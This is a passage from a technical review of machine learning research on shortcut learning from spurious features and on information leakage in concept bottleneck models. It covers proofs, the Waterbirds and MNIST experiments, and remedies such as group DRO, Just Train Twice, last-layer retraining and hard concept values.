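They then tested photographs from Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label and varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, the network did much worse on pictures where the bird and background indicated different answers, while an optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background improved accuracy on these pictures. The edits didn't change the task, so the improvements are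 good evidence that the background's size and colour contributed to the network's reliance on it. Similar edits might also reduce shortcuts in other cases, if someone knows which part of the picture is irrelevant.

Hermann and colleagues also offer a proof that nonlinearity matters. It covers networks with two layers, in the limit where the hidden layer is infinitely wide. In this limit a fixed formula called the neural tangent kernel describes training: for any two inputs, it gives the amount by which a training step on one changes the output for the other. For a linear network, sensitivity to the two features does not depend on which is more available. For a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

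a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

Here a is a feature's amplification, and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which grows with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of a and μ. Taken literally, the formula implies that the network becomes more sensitive to a feature with 85% predictivity than to one with 90% once the first feature's amplification is about 1.24 times the second's.

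That figure needs caution because the proof assumes that examples within a class hardly vary, which fits poorly with features that are wrong 10% or 15% of the time. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth-order derivative. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, and the experiments are better evidence that the effect is large enough to matter.

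### Feature learning outside neural networks

An infinitely wide network of this kind keeps its kernel fixed, whereas ordinary networks change their internal features as they train. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a rule for that change. They start from the gradient ∇f(x), which records how much the model's output f(x) would change if each input changed slightly. If W is the matrix of weights in the first layer, the rule is

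WᵀW ∝ average over training examples of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

with a corresponding rule for each later layer. In words, a layer amplifies the inputs that most affect the prediction. Whatever correlates strongly with the label gets a larger weight, whether it is a core feature or a spurious one.

The rule does not require a neural network. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with its training examples, using a similarity formula that normally stays fixed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues fit a kernel machine, compute the average on the right-hand side, use it to reweight the inputs, and repeat. The resulting models, called recursive feature machines, learn features without training the layers of a network. If the rule is correct, they should amplify strong spurious features for the same reason networks do.

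However, the paper's direct demonstrations of spurious features use fully connected networks. In one, the researchers put a small gold star in the corner of truck pictures and a black star in the corner of plane pictures, and the network came to rely on the star alone. In another, a network detected lipstick in photographs of celebrities with 90.79% accuracy. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by 3.66%, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

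A third experiment shows how a network can score well on an i.i.d. test by using a shortcut. A network trained on 553 star-marked pictures soon classified nearly all its training examples correctly, but only about 80% of the test pictures. With further training, its test accuracy rose to 99.38%. Its weights showed that it had learned to amplify the star, which also appeared in the test pictures.

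Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the rule only for gradient descent that trains one layer at a time, either in ensembles of networks or with the trained layer starting from zero. For networks trained in the usual way, the evidence is that the two sides of the formula are correlated, with a median correlation above 0.85 across 121 classification tasks.

### A proof for gradient descent

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, a 2026 paper by LaBonte and Muthukumar, follows the training of an ordinary nonlinear network from its random starting point to its final errors. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method. It repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on small batches of examples.

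Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂

so it is +1 when the first two values differ and −1 when they match. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function. Neither value says anything about the label on its own, and a model has to combine them. The third value, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples (the majority group) and is the opposite in the remaining fraction λ (the minority group). All other values are noise. The core features determine the label completely, so a perfect classifier would ignore x₃.

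LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases:

1. In a very short first phase, the signs of the weights fall into line, so that every neuron pushes the output in the direction that x₃ indicates.
2. The weight on x₃ then grows exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but from a much smaller start, because neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label by itself.
3. In the last and longest phase, the network is already confident and correct on the majority group. Examples with a confident, correct answer contribute little to each update, so there is hardly any pressure left to learn XOR.

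By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as d grows. Without the spurious feature, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn XOR.

The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network with small random starting weights, large batches and fresh data at every step. It also requires the minority share λ to be much smaller than 1/ln(d), so λ must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. This condition is the most restrictive, since real datasets have a fixed minority share.

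For a fixed λ, the evidence consists of simulations with d = 100 and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. In the simulations, networks could eventually learn XOR if λ was large enough. They did not lose the spurious feature, and separate groups of neurons came to carry the two. In the simplified calculation, the network's confidence in the spurious feature first settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 5% this is 2.94, the same weight that Bayes' rule gave in the two-feature example. The core feature then grows at a rate proportional to

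2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

Reducing the minority share from 5% to 1% cuts this rate to about a third. The model would still eventually rely mainly on the core feature, but if a developer stopped training earlier, it would rely on the shortcut.

### The effect of group size

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) also uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and finds that the number of examples carrying the spurious feature affects shortcut learning. The kernel can be split into independent patterns called eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

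Their proofs concern linear networks and data that form round clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Patterns aligned with large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. This result assumes an infinitely wide network. A second result concerns the finished model and doesn't need that assumption. If the network minimises squared error and the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the size of the weight on the direction of cluster k is

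π_k m_k / (v + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Without any variance, the shares cancel and cluster size has no effect. With v and m_k both equal to 1, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and a cluster holding 2.5% gets 0.024, about 13 times less.

This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have no availability bias. Their theorem compares features of different strength and assumes almost no variance within a class, the condition under which cluster size drops out of Lim and colleagues' formula. A linear network can therefore be unaffected by how strongly a feature appears and still neglect a rare group.

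Margin maximisation, in which the usual classification loss keeps pushing a model towards more confident answers, cannot be the only cause of shortcuts. Earlier work had blamed it, but Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on confident outputs makes a linear network converge to the squared-error solution, where large clusters still dominate.

The researchers also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on the celebrity photographs. The shortcut labels aligned more closely with the kernel's leading patterns than the true labels did. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

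### Training for the worst group

A simple remedy is to balance the training data. If a developer discards examples until waterbirds on land are as common as waterbirds on water, and does the same for landbirds, the background no longer predicts the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory predicts that this slows the initial growth of the spurious feature because it raises λ. But the Waterbirds training data has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so full balancing would leave very few examples.

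Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps all the data and changes the objective. Sagawa and colleagues divide the training examples into groups by label and spurious feature, which gives four groups for Waterbirds. Instead of the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

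where n_g is the number of examples in group g and the sum runs over those examples. A developer has to know the group of every training example, but the model doesn't need that information at test time.

In the two-feature example, a classifier that follows s gets every example wrong in the groups where s and the label differ, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A classifier that follows c gets 90% right in every group. Group DRO therefore reverses the choice and selects the core feature, which lowers i.i.d. accuracy by five percentage points.

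On Waterbirds, the gain depended on how Sagawa and colleagues trained the network:

| Training | Ordinary: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until the network fits the training data | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

Once a large network has memorised the training pictures, its loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not help under standard settings. That fits their results on the celebrity photographs, where both methods reached 41.1%, but on Waterbirds group DRO gained 17 points. The weight penalty and early stopping prevent memorisation. Under ordinary training, the network then fits the common groups at the expense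 of the rare ones, whereas under group DRO it has to learn a rule that works for every group.

With the strong penalty, accuracy still drops more from training pictures to test pictures in small groups than in large ones. The drop was 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant chosen by the developer. This adds about eight times as much to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, so training focuses more on the rare group.

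### Training twice

Labelling the background of every training picture is expensive. Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to find the rare groups from a model's mistakes instead:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but only briefly.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on all the data, counting the collected examples several times over.

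The method needs no group labels for the training data. In the two-feature example, the first model follows s, so its mistakes are exactly the 5% of examples where s is wrong. Counting each of these more than 2.1 times makes the core feature more reliable than s when the two disagree. Counting them 19 times makes s useless, because it then matches the label in only half of the weighted data. But a weight above 171 would make the best classifier predict the opposite of what s indicates. Choosing a good weight is difficult without at least some examples whose group is known.

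The method also depends on when the first model stops training. Sagawa and colleagues trained a Waterbirds network to convergence, and it made no mistakes on its training pictures, so step 2 would have collected nothing. With early stopping, the network correctly classified only 7.1% of the training pictures in its worst group, so step 2 would have collected nearly all of that group.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof supports the method's assumption that networks learn spurious features faster than core ones. It also indicates that the first model's training can be stopped too early, because its mistakes may have little to do with the minority group until the weight on the spurious feature has outgrown the rest. The proof covers only a case with one spurious feature that is much simpler than the core one. If a core feature were easier to learn than the spurious one, the first model's mistakes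 could be on examples that are merely difficult or mislabelled, and the second model would give those examples extra weight.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. A developer trains the network in the ordinary way. They then freeze every layer except the last, which combines the network's internal features into an answer, and fit a new last layer on data where the groups are equally common. The best-known version is Deep Feature Reweighting, by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson. It needs group labels only for the data used to refit the last layer, and this dataset can be small because the last layer has few parameters.

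Whether retraining works with some layers frozen depends on how much of the core feature survives in those layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured this for four image architectures, each divided into six blocks of layers. They trained networks on clean data, in which the spurious feature did not predict the label, and on skewed data, in which it almost always did. In their Waterbirds experiments, a ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1% on clean test pictures after training on clean data, and 18.2% after training on data in which 127 of every 128 pictures were skewed.

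A further experiment trained the early blocks of each network on skewed data and the later blocks on clean data. If clean data could not restore the accuracy, the early blocks must have lost core features. When only the final layer learned from clean data, between 67% and 88% of the extra error disappeared, depending on the architecture and dataset. On Waterbirds the range was 67% to 80%. For the ResNet-18, this would bring the error down from 18.2% to about 7%, so most but not all of the core information was still available to the last layer.

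The reverse arrangement, with clean early blocks and skewed later ones, showed where the networks encoded the spurious feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers do most of this encoding. The clearest support comes from DeiT-Ti, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, which did about 80% of its encoding of a watermark in the corner of the picture in its second and third blocks. The other three architectures encoded more of the watermark in the fourth block than in any other. In the celebrity photographs, where the spurious feature was gender, about 60% of the encoding was in the fifth of the six blocks. No single block accounted for the whole failure in any experiment. The measurements also helped predict which layers would benefit from a different learning rate or from freezing, but the answer varied so much that the researchers recommend choosing these treatments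 separately for each dataset and architecture.

These results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which probably had useful features for birds and faces before they were trained on the skewed data. A network trained only on skewed data may never learn the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a fixed minority share support last-layer retraining, because separate groups of neurons carried the core and spurious features, and a new last layer could give more weight to the core group. In their theorem for extreme correlations, however, the core feature hardly grows, so a new last layer would have little core signal to use. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test cannot distinguish these situations because it examines only a network's output, not its hidden layers.

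The methods need different amounts of group information, but each needs a way to find examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. Group DRO and last-layer retraining rely on people to label the groups, and so to decide which feature is spurious. Just Train Twice uses the examples an early model gets wrong, assuming that whatever the model learned first is the shortcut.

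## How do concept representations come to leak information?

Making a model predict through named concepts can also remedy shortcuts, but only if the value for "black wings", for example, carries information only about black wings. Ordinary training does not guarantee this.

Suppose that two properties of an input, a and b, are each present half the time, independently of each other. The label is "a and b", and the dataset has annotations only for a. A soft concept encoder could return these values:

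| Input | Share of inputs | True value of a | Encoder's value for a | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a absent | 50% | 0 | 0 | no |
| a present, b absent | 25% | 1 | 0.9 | no |
| both present | 25% | 1 | 1.0 | yes |

A label predictor that receives the true value of a can determine the label when a is absent but has to guess when a is present, so it is right 75% of the time. Knowing a reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.811 bits to 0.5, so a carries 0.311 bits about the label. As with the four bird species, every encoder value rounds to the true value of a, but the unrounded values carry all 0.811 bits, so a label predictor that answers "yes" only above 0.95 is right 100% of the time. The extra 0.5 bits are information about b, stored in the value for a.

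### Two definitions

Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the label. Espinosa Zarlenga writes task leakage and inter-concept leakage as two inequalities:

task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), where j is a different concept

The a-and-b example meets both conditions.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines inter-concept leakage slightly differently. Its score compares I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ), the information that two learned representations share, with I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), the information that the true concepts share, after scaling each by the uncertainty of the variables involved. The two definitions can disagree. For example, if the values for "black wings" and "hooked beak" both vary with the brightness of the photograph, they share information, which raises the score. But if brightness is unrelated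 to whether the beak is really hooked, Espinosa Zarlenga's condition does not hold.

Both definitions apply to one concept at a time, so they can capture leakage that a definition for the whole set misses. Suppose the label is "exactly one of two annotated concepts is present". Neither concept alone provides any information about this label. If the encoder computes the label and stores it in the first concept's value, that value carries a full bit of task leakage. Makonnen and colleagues use I(Y; Ĉ | C), which is zero here because the two true concepts together determine the label.

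### Joint training rewards leakage

Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, and leakage can lower this total. With the usual classification loss, returning 0.9 instead of 1 raises the concept loss by 0.105 for each input that has a without b. These are a quarter of the inputs, so the average concept loss rises by 0.026. The average label loss can then fall by 0.347, from the lowest value possible using only the true value of a to almost zero. Leakage therefore lowers the total unless λ is above about 13. If the encoder returned 0.99 instead of 0.9, the concept loss would rise so little that λ would have to exceed about 138 to prevent this, provided that the label predictor could still learn to separate 0.99 from 1.

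Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed the effect with the same knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues. They trained models, each using only one of the ten clinical concepts, and compared each model with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the recorded true value of the same concept. The table gives the root mean square error on the arthritis grade, with averages calculated from the ten figures they report for each method.

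| Training | One concept: range | One concept: average | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, models predicted the grade almost as well from one concept as from ten, and much better than from that concept's true value. The learned value must have carried information about the grade beyond the single clinical sign it was supposed to describe.

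Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that sequential and independent models perform about as well as the oracle, because their encoders aren't rewarded for predicting the grade during training. That is roughly right, but the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth. Most of the differences are several times the variation between training runs, which suggests that some information leaks even when the encoder never trains on the label.

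Increasing λ reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. Parisini and colleagues trained models with a range of λ values on three artificial datasets and found that leakage fell to a minimum above zero, which differed between types of model. When λ was above about 10, the models often learned the label poorly or leaked more. Models with the same accuracy can leak different amounts. On one dataset of computer-drawn shapes, models with λ at 0.1 and 0.01 both got every concept and label right, but the model with λ at 0.01 leaked more.

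### Soft values leak without joint training

Mahinpei and colleagues tested sequential training on a task where the true concept values could not help. The task was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every picture. They trained the concept encoder first, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on the two probabilities it produced. Odd and even digits were equally common, so the true concept values would have given 50% accuracy, but the label predictor reached 69%.

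The encoder's probability for "is 4" depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Every picture gets a "no", but with varying confidence. In this experiment, that confidence correlated with the picture's position along the direction in which the pictures varied most (−0.72 for "is 4" and −0.67 for "is 5"). A model that used only this position could tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

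Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the experiment and got 67.3% accuracy with soft values and 50.5% with rounded ones. With no digits removed, soft values gave 64.2% and rounded ones 59.6%. The rounded result is almost exactly what the two concepts should allow, since they identify a fifth of the digits and the model has to guess the rest.

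They also explain the effect with a simpler dataset of points on a plane. The points form four clusters, with centres at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to one of the upper two clusters, and the labels from bottom to top are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label, because the upper and lower pairs each contain one cluster with each label. But an encoder that learns the concept learns something close to a point's height. If it passed the height through the sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability, the cluster centres would get 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Rounding these values gives the correct concept, but the unrounded values still separate all four clusters. In the experiment, soft values gave 85.6% accuracy on the label, and rounded values gave 49.5%.

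How much information leaks also depends on choices unrelated to the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues made another artificial dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model that passed on the encoder's raw scores reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a model that used the features directly. Converting the scores into probabilities reduced the accuracy to 89.5%. The 95.9% accuracy is not evidence that the concepts were well chosen, because most of the advantage over guessing came from the input features behind the scores.

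### Random concepts and rounded values

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts. They took pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values. Each boundary defined a concept that was true for pictures on one side and false for those on the other. They again trained models to tell odd digits from even ones, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

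| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. The advantage of soft values grew with the number of concepts, as expected if each value preserved a little more of the picture. Predictions from the hard values were also far better than guessing. Each yes-or-no answer places the picture on one side of a boundary, and ten answers can sort pictures into hundreds of regions. Pictures of the same digit tend to fall in the same regions.

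Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may be a problem whatever form the representation takes. Lockhart and colleagues disagree. They consider leakage "solely a symptom" of soft values and say that rounding prevents it completely. The random concepts do not settle this, because their true values were themselves informative about the digits. If a rounded value always equals the true value of its concept, it cannot contain information that the true value lacks. The 78.3% accuracy is therefore evidence that a model can be fairly accurate with meaningless concepts, but not evidence of leakage in this sense.

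Rounded values can still leak information through the encoder's mistakes. In the a-and-b case, suppose that a hard encoder misses a in one fifth of the inputs that have a but not b, and makes no other errors, so that its output for a is correct 95% of the time. Its "yes" is now better evidence for b than the true value of a would be, because it answers "yes" for fewer of the inputs without b. A label predictor trained on its output reaches 80% accuracy instead of 75%, and the output carries 0.365 bits about the label instead of 0.311. Similarly, an encoder for real photographs might mistake dark brown wings for black mainly in certain species, and the mistake would then help to identify them. With rounding, only the encoder's errors can leak information, so there is little leakage when concept accuracy is high.

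### Missing concepts

Leakage can improve a model's label predictions more when the annotated concepts are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga measures incompleteness as I(Y; X | C), the information about the label Y that the input X contains beyond the true concepts C. In the a-and-b case, this is the half bit that leaked.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested the effect with three numbers drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The model received seven nonlinear functions of these numbers. Each of the three concepts was whether one of the numbers was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. A network that received the true values of only two concepts had an AUC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 75%. These are the best scores possible from two concepts, because they agree only half the time, and when they disagree the label depends on the third. (Mahinpei and colleagues miscalculate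 the maximum accuracy as about 83%.) A jointly trained concept bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999.

To find the missing information, the researchers tried to predict each true concept from each of the model's concept values. The three concepts are independent, so a value that represents only its own concept should predict the others no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). The model's two values predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. In a model with all three concepts annotated, each value predicted the other concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Joint training therefore caused some leakage even when no concept was missing, and omitting one increased it.

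Parisini and colleagues found the same pattern after removing about a third of the concepts from each of their three datasets, which lowered the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts from 100% to between 66% and 79%. They tested each dataset at low, medium and high λ, and leakage was greater with the incomplete concepts in eight of the nine comparisons. At high λ, removing concepts usually made little difference to task leakage, but inter-concept leakage was still higher.

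Leakage can occur even with a complete set of concepts if the label predictor is too simple. Developers often choose a linear label predictor, which adds up weighted concept values, because people can read its weights. It cannot compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present from their true values, but a flexible encoder can compute this and store the result in the concept values. When Parisini and colleagues gave linear label predictors tasks that were not linear in the concepts, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons. On the dataset of computer-drawn shapes, soft models reached 99.8% accuracy, while hard models with the same kind of label predictor reached 85.4%.

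### Side channels

One possible remedy is to give the model another place to encode the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unannotated value to the model that lacked a concept, hoping this value would learn the missing concept and leave the other two free of leaked information. They report that it did not do so consistently. Across training runs, the third value predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and the two annotated values still predicted it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

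Their figures support the extra value more than they suggest. An AUC near 0 means that a value predicts a concept almost perfectly but with the sign reversed, and training does not fix the sign of an unannotated value. The wide spread around 0.4 therefore suggests that the extra value often carried the missing concept, with either sign. More than half of the leakage that the missing concept had added to the two annotated values also disappeared. Some remained, probably because the joint loss is the same wherever the model stores the missing information.

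Larger side channels give the label predictor direct access to features of the input. In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, a model with 22 annotated bird attributes and a side channel of 500 unlabelled values identified the species in 73.3% of photographs. A separately trained model with the same attributes but no side channel did so in 47.6%.

Researchers disagree about whether extra information in a side channel counts as leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga treats a side channel as a representation shared by all the concepts, so any extra information in it has leaked. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow, but makes an exception for models with side channels because they can legitimately exceed that limit. The exception is reasonable if leakage means extra information in the representation of a particular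 concept, since a side channel can carry a lot of information while the value for "black wings" remains accurate and contains nothing extra.

### Why decorrelating the concepts does not help

Chen and colleagues introduced concept whitening in 2020 to separate the representations of different concepts. The method transforms a layer of the network so that its dimensions are uncorrelated, then rotates the result so that particular dimensions line up with particular concepts.

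Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to pictures of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to say whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left out "is 3". They chose a training run that passed the checks Chen and colleagues had proposed. Even so, a separate network could predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "no", since each concept applies to one digit in six. The label predictor's weights were also a misleading explanation, because the two aligned concepts matter equally for the task but received weights of 0.874 and 0.056.

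Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, each "dimension" in this design is a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. The checks reduce the grid to a single number, while later layers can use all of it. Second, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, u and u² have zero correlation, yet u determines u² exactly. They therefore suggest minimising the mutual information between dimensions when the concepts are believed to be independent, but add that even this would not stop one dimension from representing several concepts at once.

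### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models, a design from 2022, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. For each concept the encoder produces two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and uses them to estimate the probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

p × (vector for "present") + (1 − p) × (vector for "absent")

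The concept loss applies only to p. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it contains all the information about what it represents, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The concept loss rewards sufficiency. When the representation is a single soft value, the loss also penalises values between 0 and 1, though often only slightly. A vector can satisfy the loss and still contain almost any other information about the input.

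Parisini and colleagues trained such models with a vector of 16 numbers for each concept. The concepts were yes-or-no, so faithful vectors would form two clusters, but the vectors also grouped by label at every setting they tried. Models whose vectors carried more information about the label were more accurate on the task, while concept accuracy showed no such relation. This suggests that much of the models' task accuracy came from task leakage.

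Raising λ reduced leakage in the probabilities, as in ordinary concept bottleneck models, but unexpectedly increased the information each vector contained about the other concepts. The researchers had chosen datasets in which the true concepts were nearly or completely independent, so the vectors were not just reflecting real links between concepts. They found no setting that both improved concept learning and reduced inter-concept leakage.

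*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, reports similar differences between designs. It gives average task leakage as a share of the uncertainty about the label:

| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM, a probabilistic design | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

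These figures come from a single training run, so the small difference between the second and third models may not mean much. According to the study, ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so there is little reason for information about the label to enter the concept values. Its near-zero scores therefore do not show that it reasons through its concepts.

### Concepts from language models

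To avoid the cost of human annotation, many recent models use a language model to list concepts and another model to decide which pictures show them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that these models, too, can leak information even when their concept predictions are accurate. In its example, a model that classifies people as male or female stores the name of a basketball team in the value for "young".

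Yan and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing the concepts with random words can give similar accuracy, a result cited in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026). The explanation is probably the same as for Mahinpei and colleagues' random boundaries. A soft score for how well a picture matches a word preserves some information about the picture even if the word is irrelevant, and many such scores together preserve a lot.

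Annotation by another model can also put information about the label into the concept data before training starts. VLG-CBM, a method from 2024, takes concepts from a language model and uses an object detector to find them in the pictures. De Santis and colleagues report that it still leaks because the annotation depends on the class. If the detector looks for a hooked beak only in pictures of species that the language model listed as having one, a "yes" for "hooked beak" also shows that the bird belongs to one of those species. An encoder that learned these annotations perfectly would reproduce the leak, and comparing its output with the annotations would not reveal it.

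## When does concept leakage do harm, and can it be controlled?

Leakage raised the accuracy of the a-and-b model from 75% to 100%, but the gain disappears when someone corrects the concept. For inputs with a but not b, the encoder returned 0.9, and the label predictor output "no" because that value is below 0.95. If a person sees that a is present and sets the value to 1.0, the label predictor outputs "yes", which is wrong. These inputs make up a quarter of the total, so accuracy falls back to 75% if the person sets a to its true value for every input.

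The person and the encoder were both right about a, since 0.9 already rounded to the correct answer. Changing only the values that round to the wrong answer would have avoided the loss in this case. But intervention experiments normally replace every selected value with 1 or 0, whether or not it already rounded to the correct answer.

Verghese and colleagues call this failure intervention harm. Let S be the set of concepts that a person corrects, and R_S the model's average loss on the label after those corrections, with everything else in the representation left as it was. The harm is the difference from the loss with no corrections at all:

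η(S) = R_S − R_∅

An intervention is harmful if this number is positive. Verghese and colleagues call this endpoint harm when S contains every annotated concept and partial harm when S contains only some. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the a-and-b model has an endpoint harm of 0.25.

### The objections to leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga finds three objections to leakage in the literature, which are that it damages interventions, reduces interpretability and creates safety risks. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) raised the first in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They report that training the label predictor on concept probabilities instead of true values improves its predictions but corrupts the concepts and makes correcting them less useful. In tests on three image datasets for *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato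 and Ortega also found that standard concept bottleneck models sometimes made more errors as more concepts were corrected. On a dataset of animal photographs where every design leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for all of them.

Margeloiu et al. and Mahinpei et al. first raised the interpretability objection, concluding that leakage makes it misleading to interpret a prediction through its concepts. If the value for "black wings" also contains information about the shape of the beak, a list of concept values no longer shows why the model chose a species.

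Espinosa Zarlenga has two replies. The first is that researchers have no agreed way to measure interpretability, so the objection cannot be tested until its proponents say what would count against it. The second is that when the concept set is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The second reply is weaker. A hard model with an incomplete concept set will often predict the wrong species, but a user who has the label predictor can recompute that prediction exactly from the displayed concepts. The user can't do that with a leaky model. The objection can therefore be tested in at least one way, by checking whether people can work out a model's answer from the concepts it displays.

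Fewer researchers raise the safety objection, among them Marconato and colleagues and Parisini and colleagues. One concern is that a label predictor may exploit spurious correlations stored in the concept representations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this as a legitimate worry but regards it as a general problem of neural networks. The other concern is about data that differ from the training data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga and four co-authors argue that leakage can severely reduce the value of interventions on such data.

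Suppose a variant of the a-and-b model stores b in a side channel, so that a person who corrects a leaves b unchanged. The model is always right on familiar inputs. Now suppose a new camera changes the images so that the side channel shows b as present when it is absent, and vice versa. Even if the person corrects every value of a, the model is wrong whenever a is present, so its accuracy is 50%. A model that used only a would still be 75% accurate. The person cannot repair the side channel, because it has no name and no true value to enter.

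The 2025 paper proposes MixCEM, a design that keeps each concept's leaked information in a separate component. During training, it randomly switches that component off so that the label predictor cannot depend on it too heavily.

### Hard values and richer concept predictors

The most direct way to prevent leakage is to train the label predictor on true concept values and give it rounded values at test time. Makonnen and colleagues trace this recommendation to Margeloiu and colleagues, and add that it lowers accuracy because the two parts of the model cannot adapt to each other during training. On the bird photographs, independent training was less accurate than joint training even with soft values. Lockhart and colleagues proposed a way to keep soft values using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with different units randomly switched off. They report that the resulting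 concept predictions contain no leaked information.

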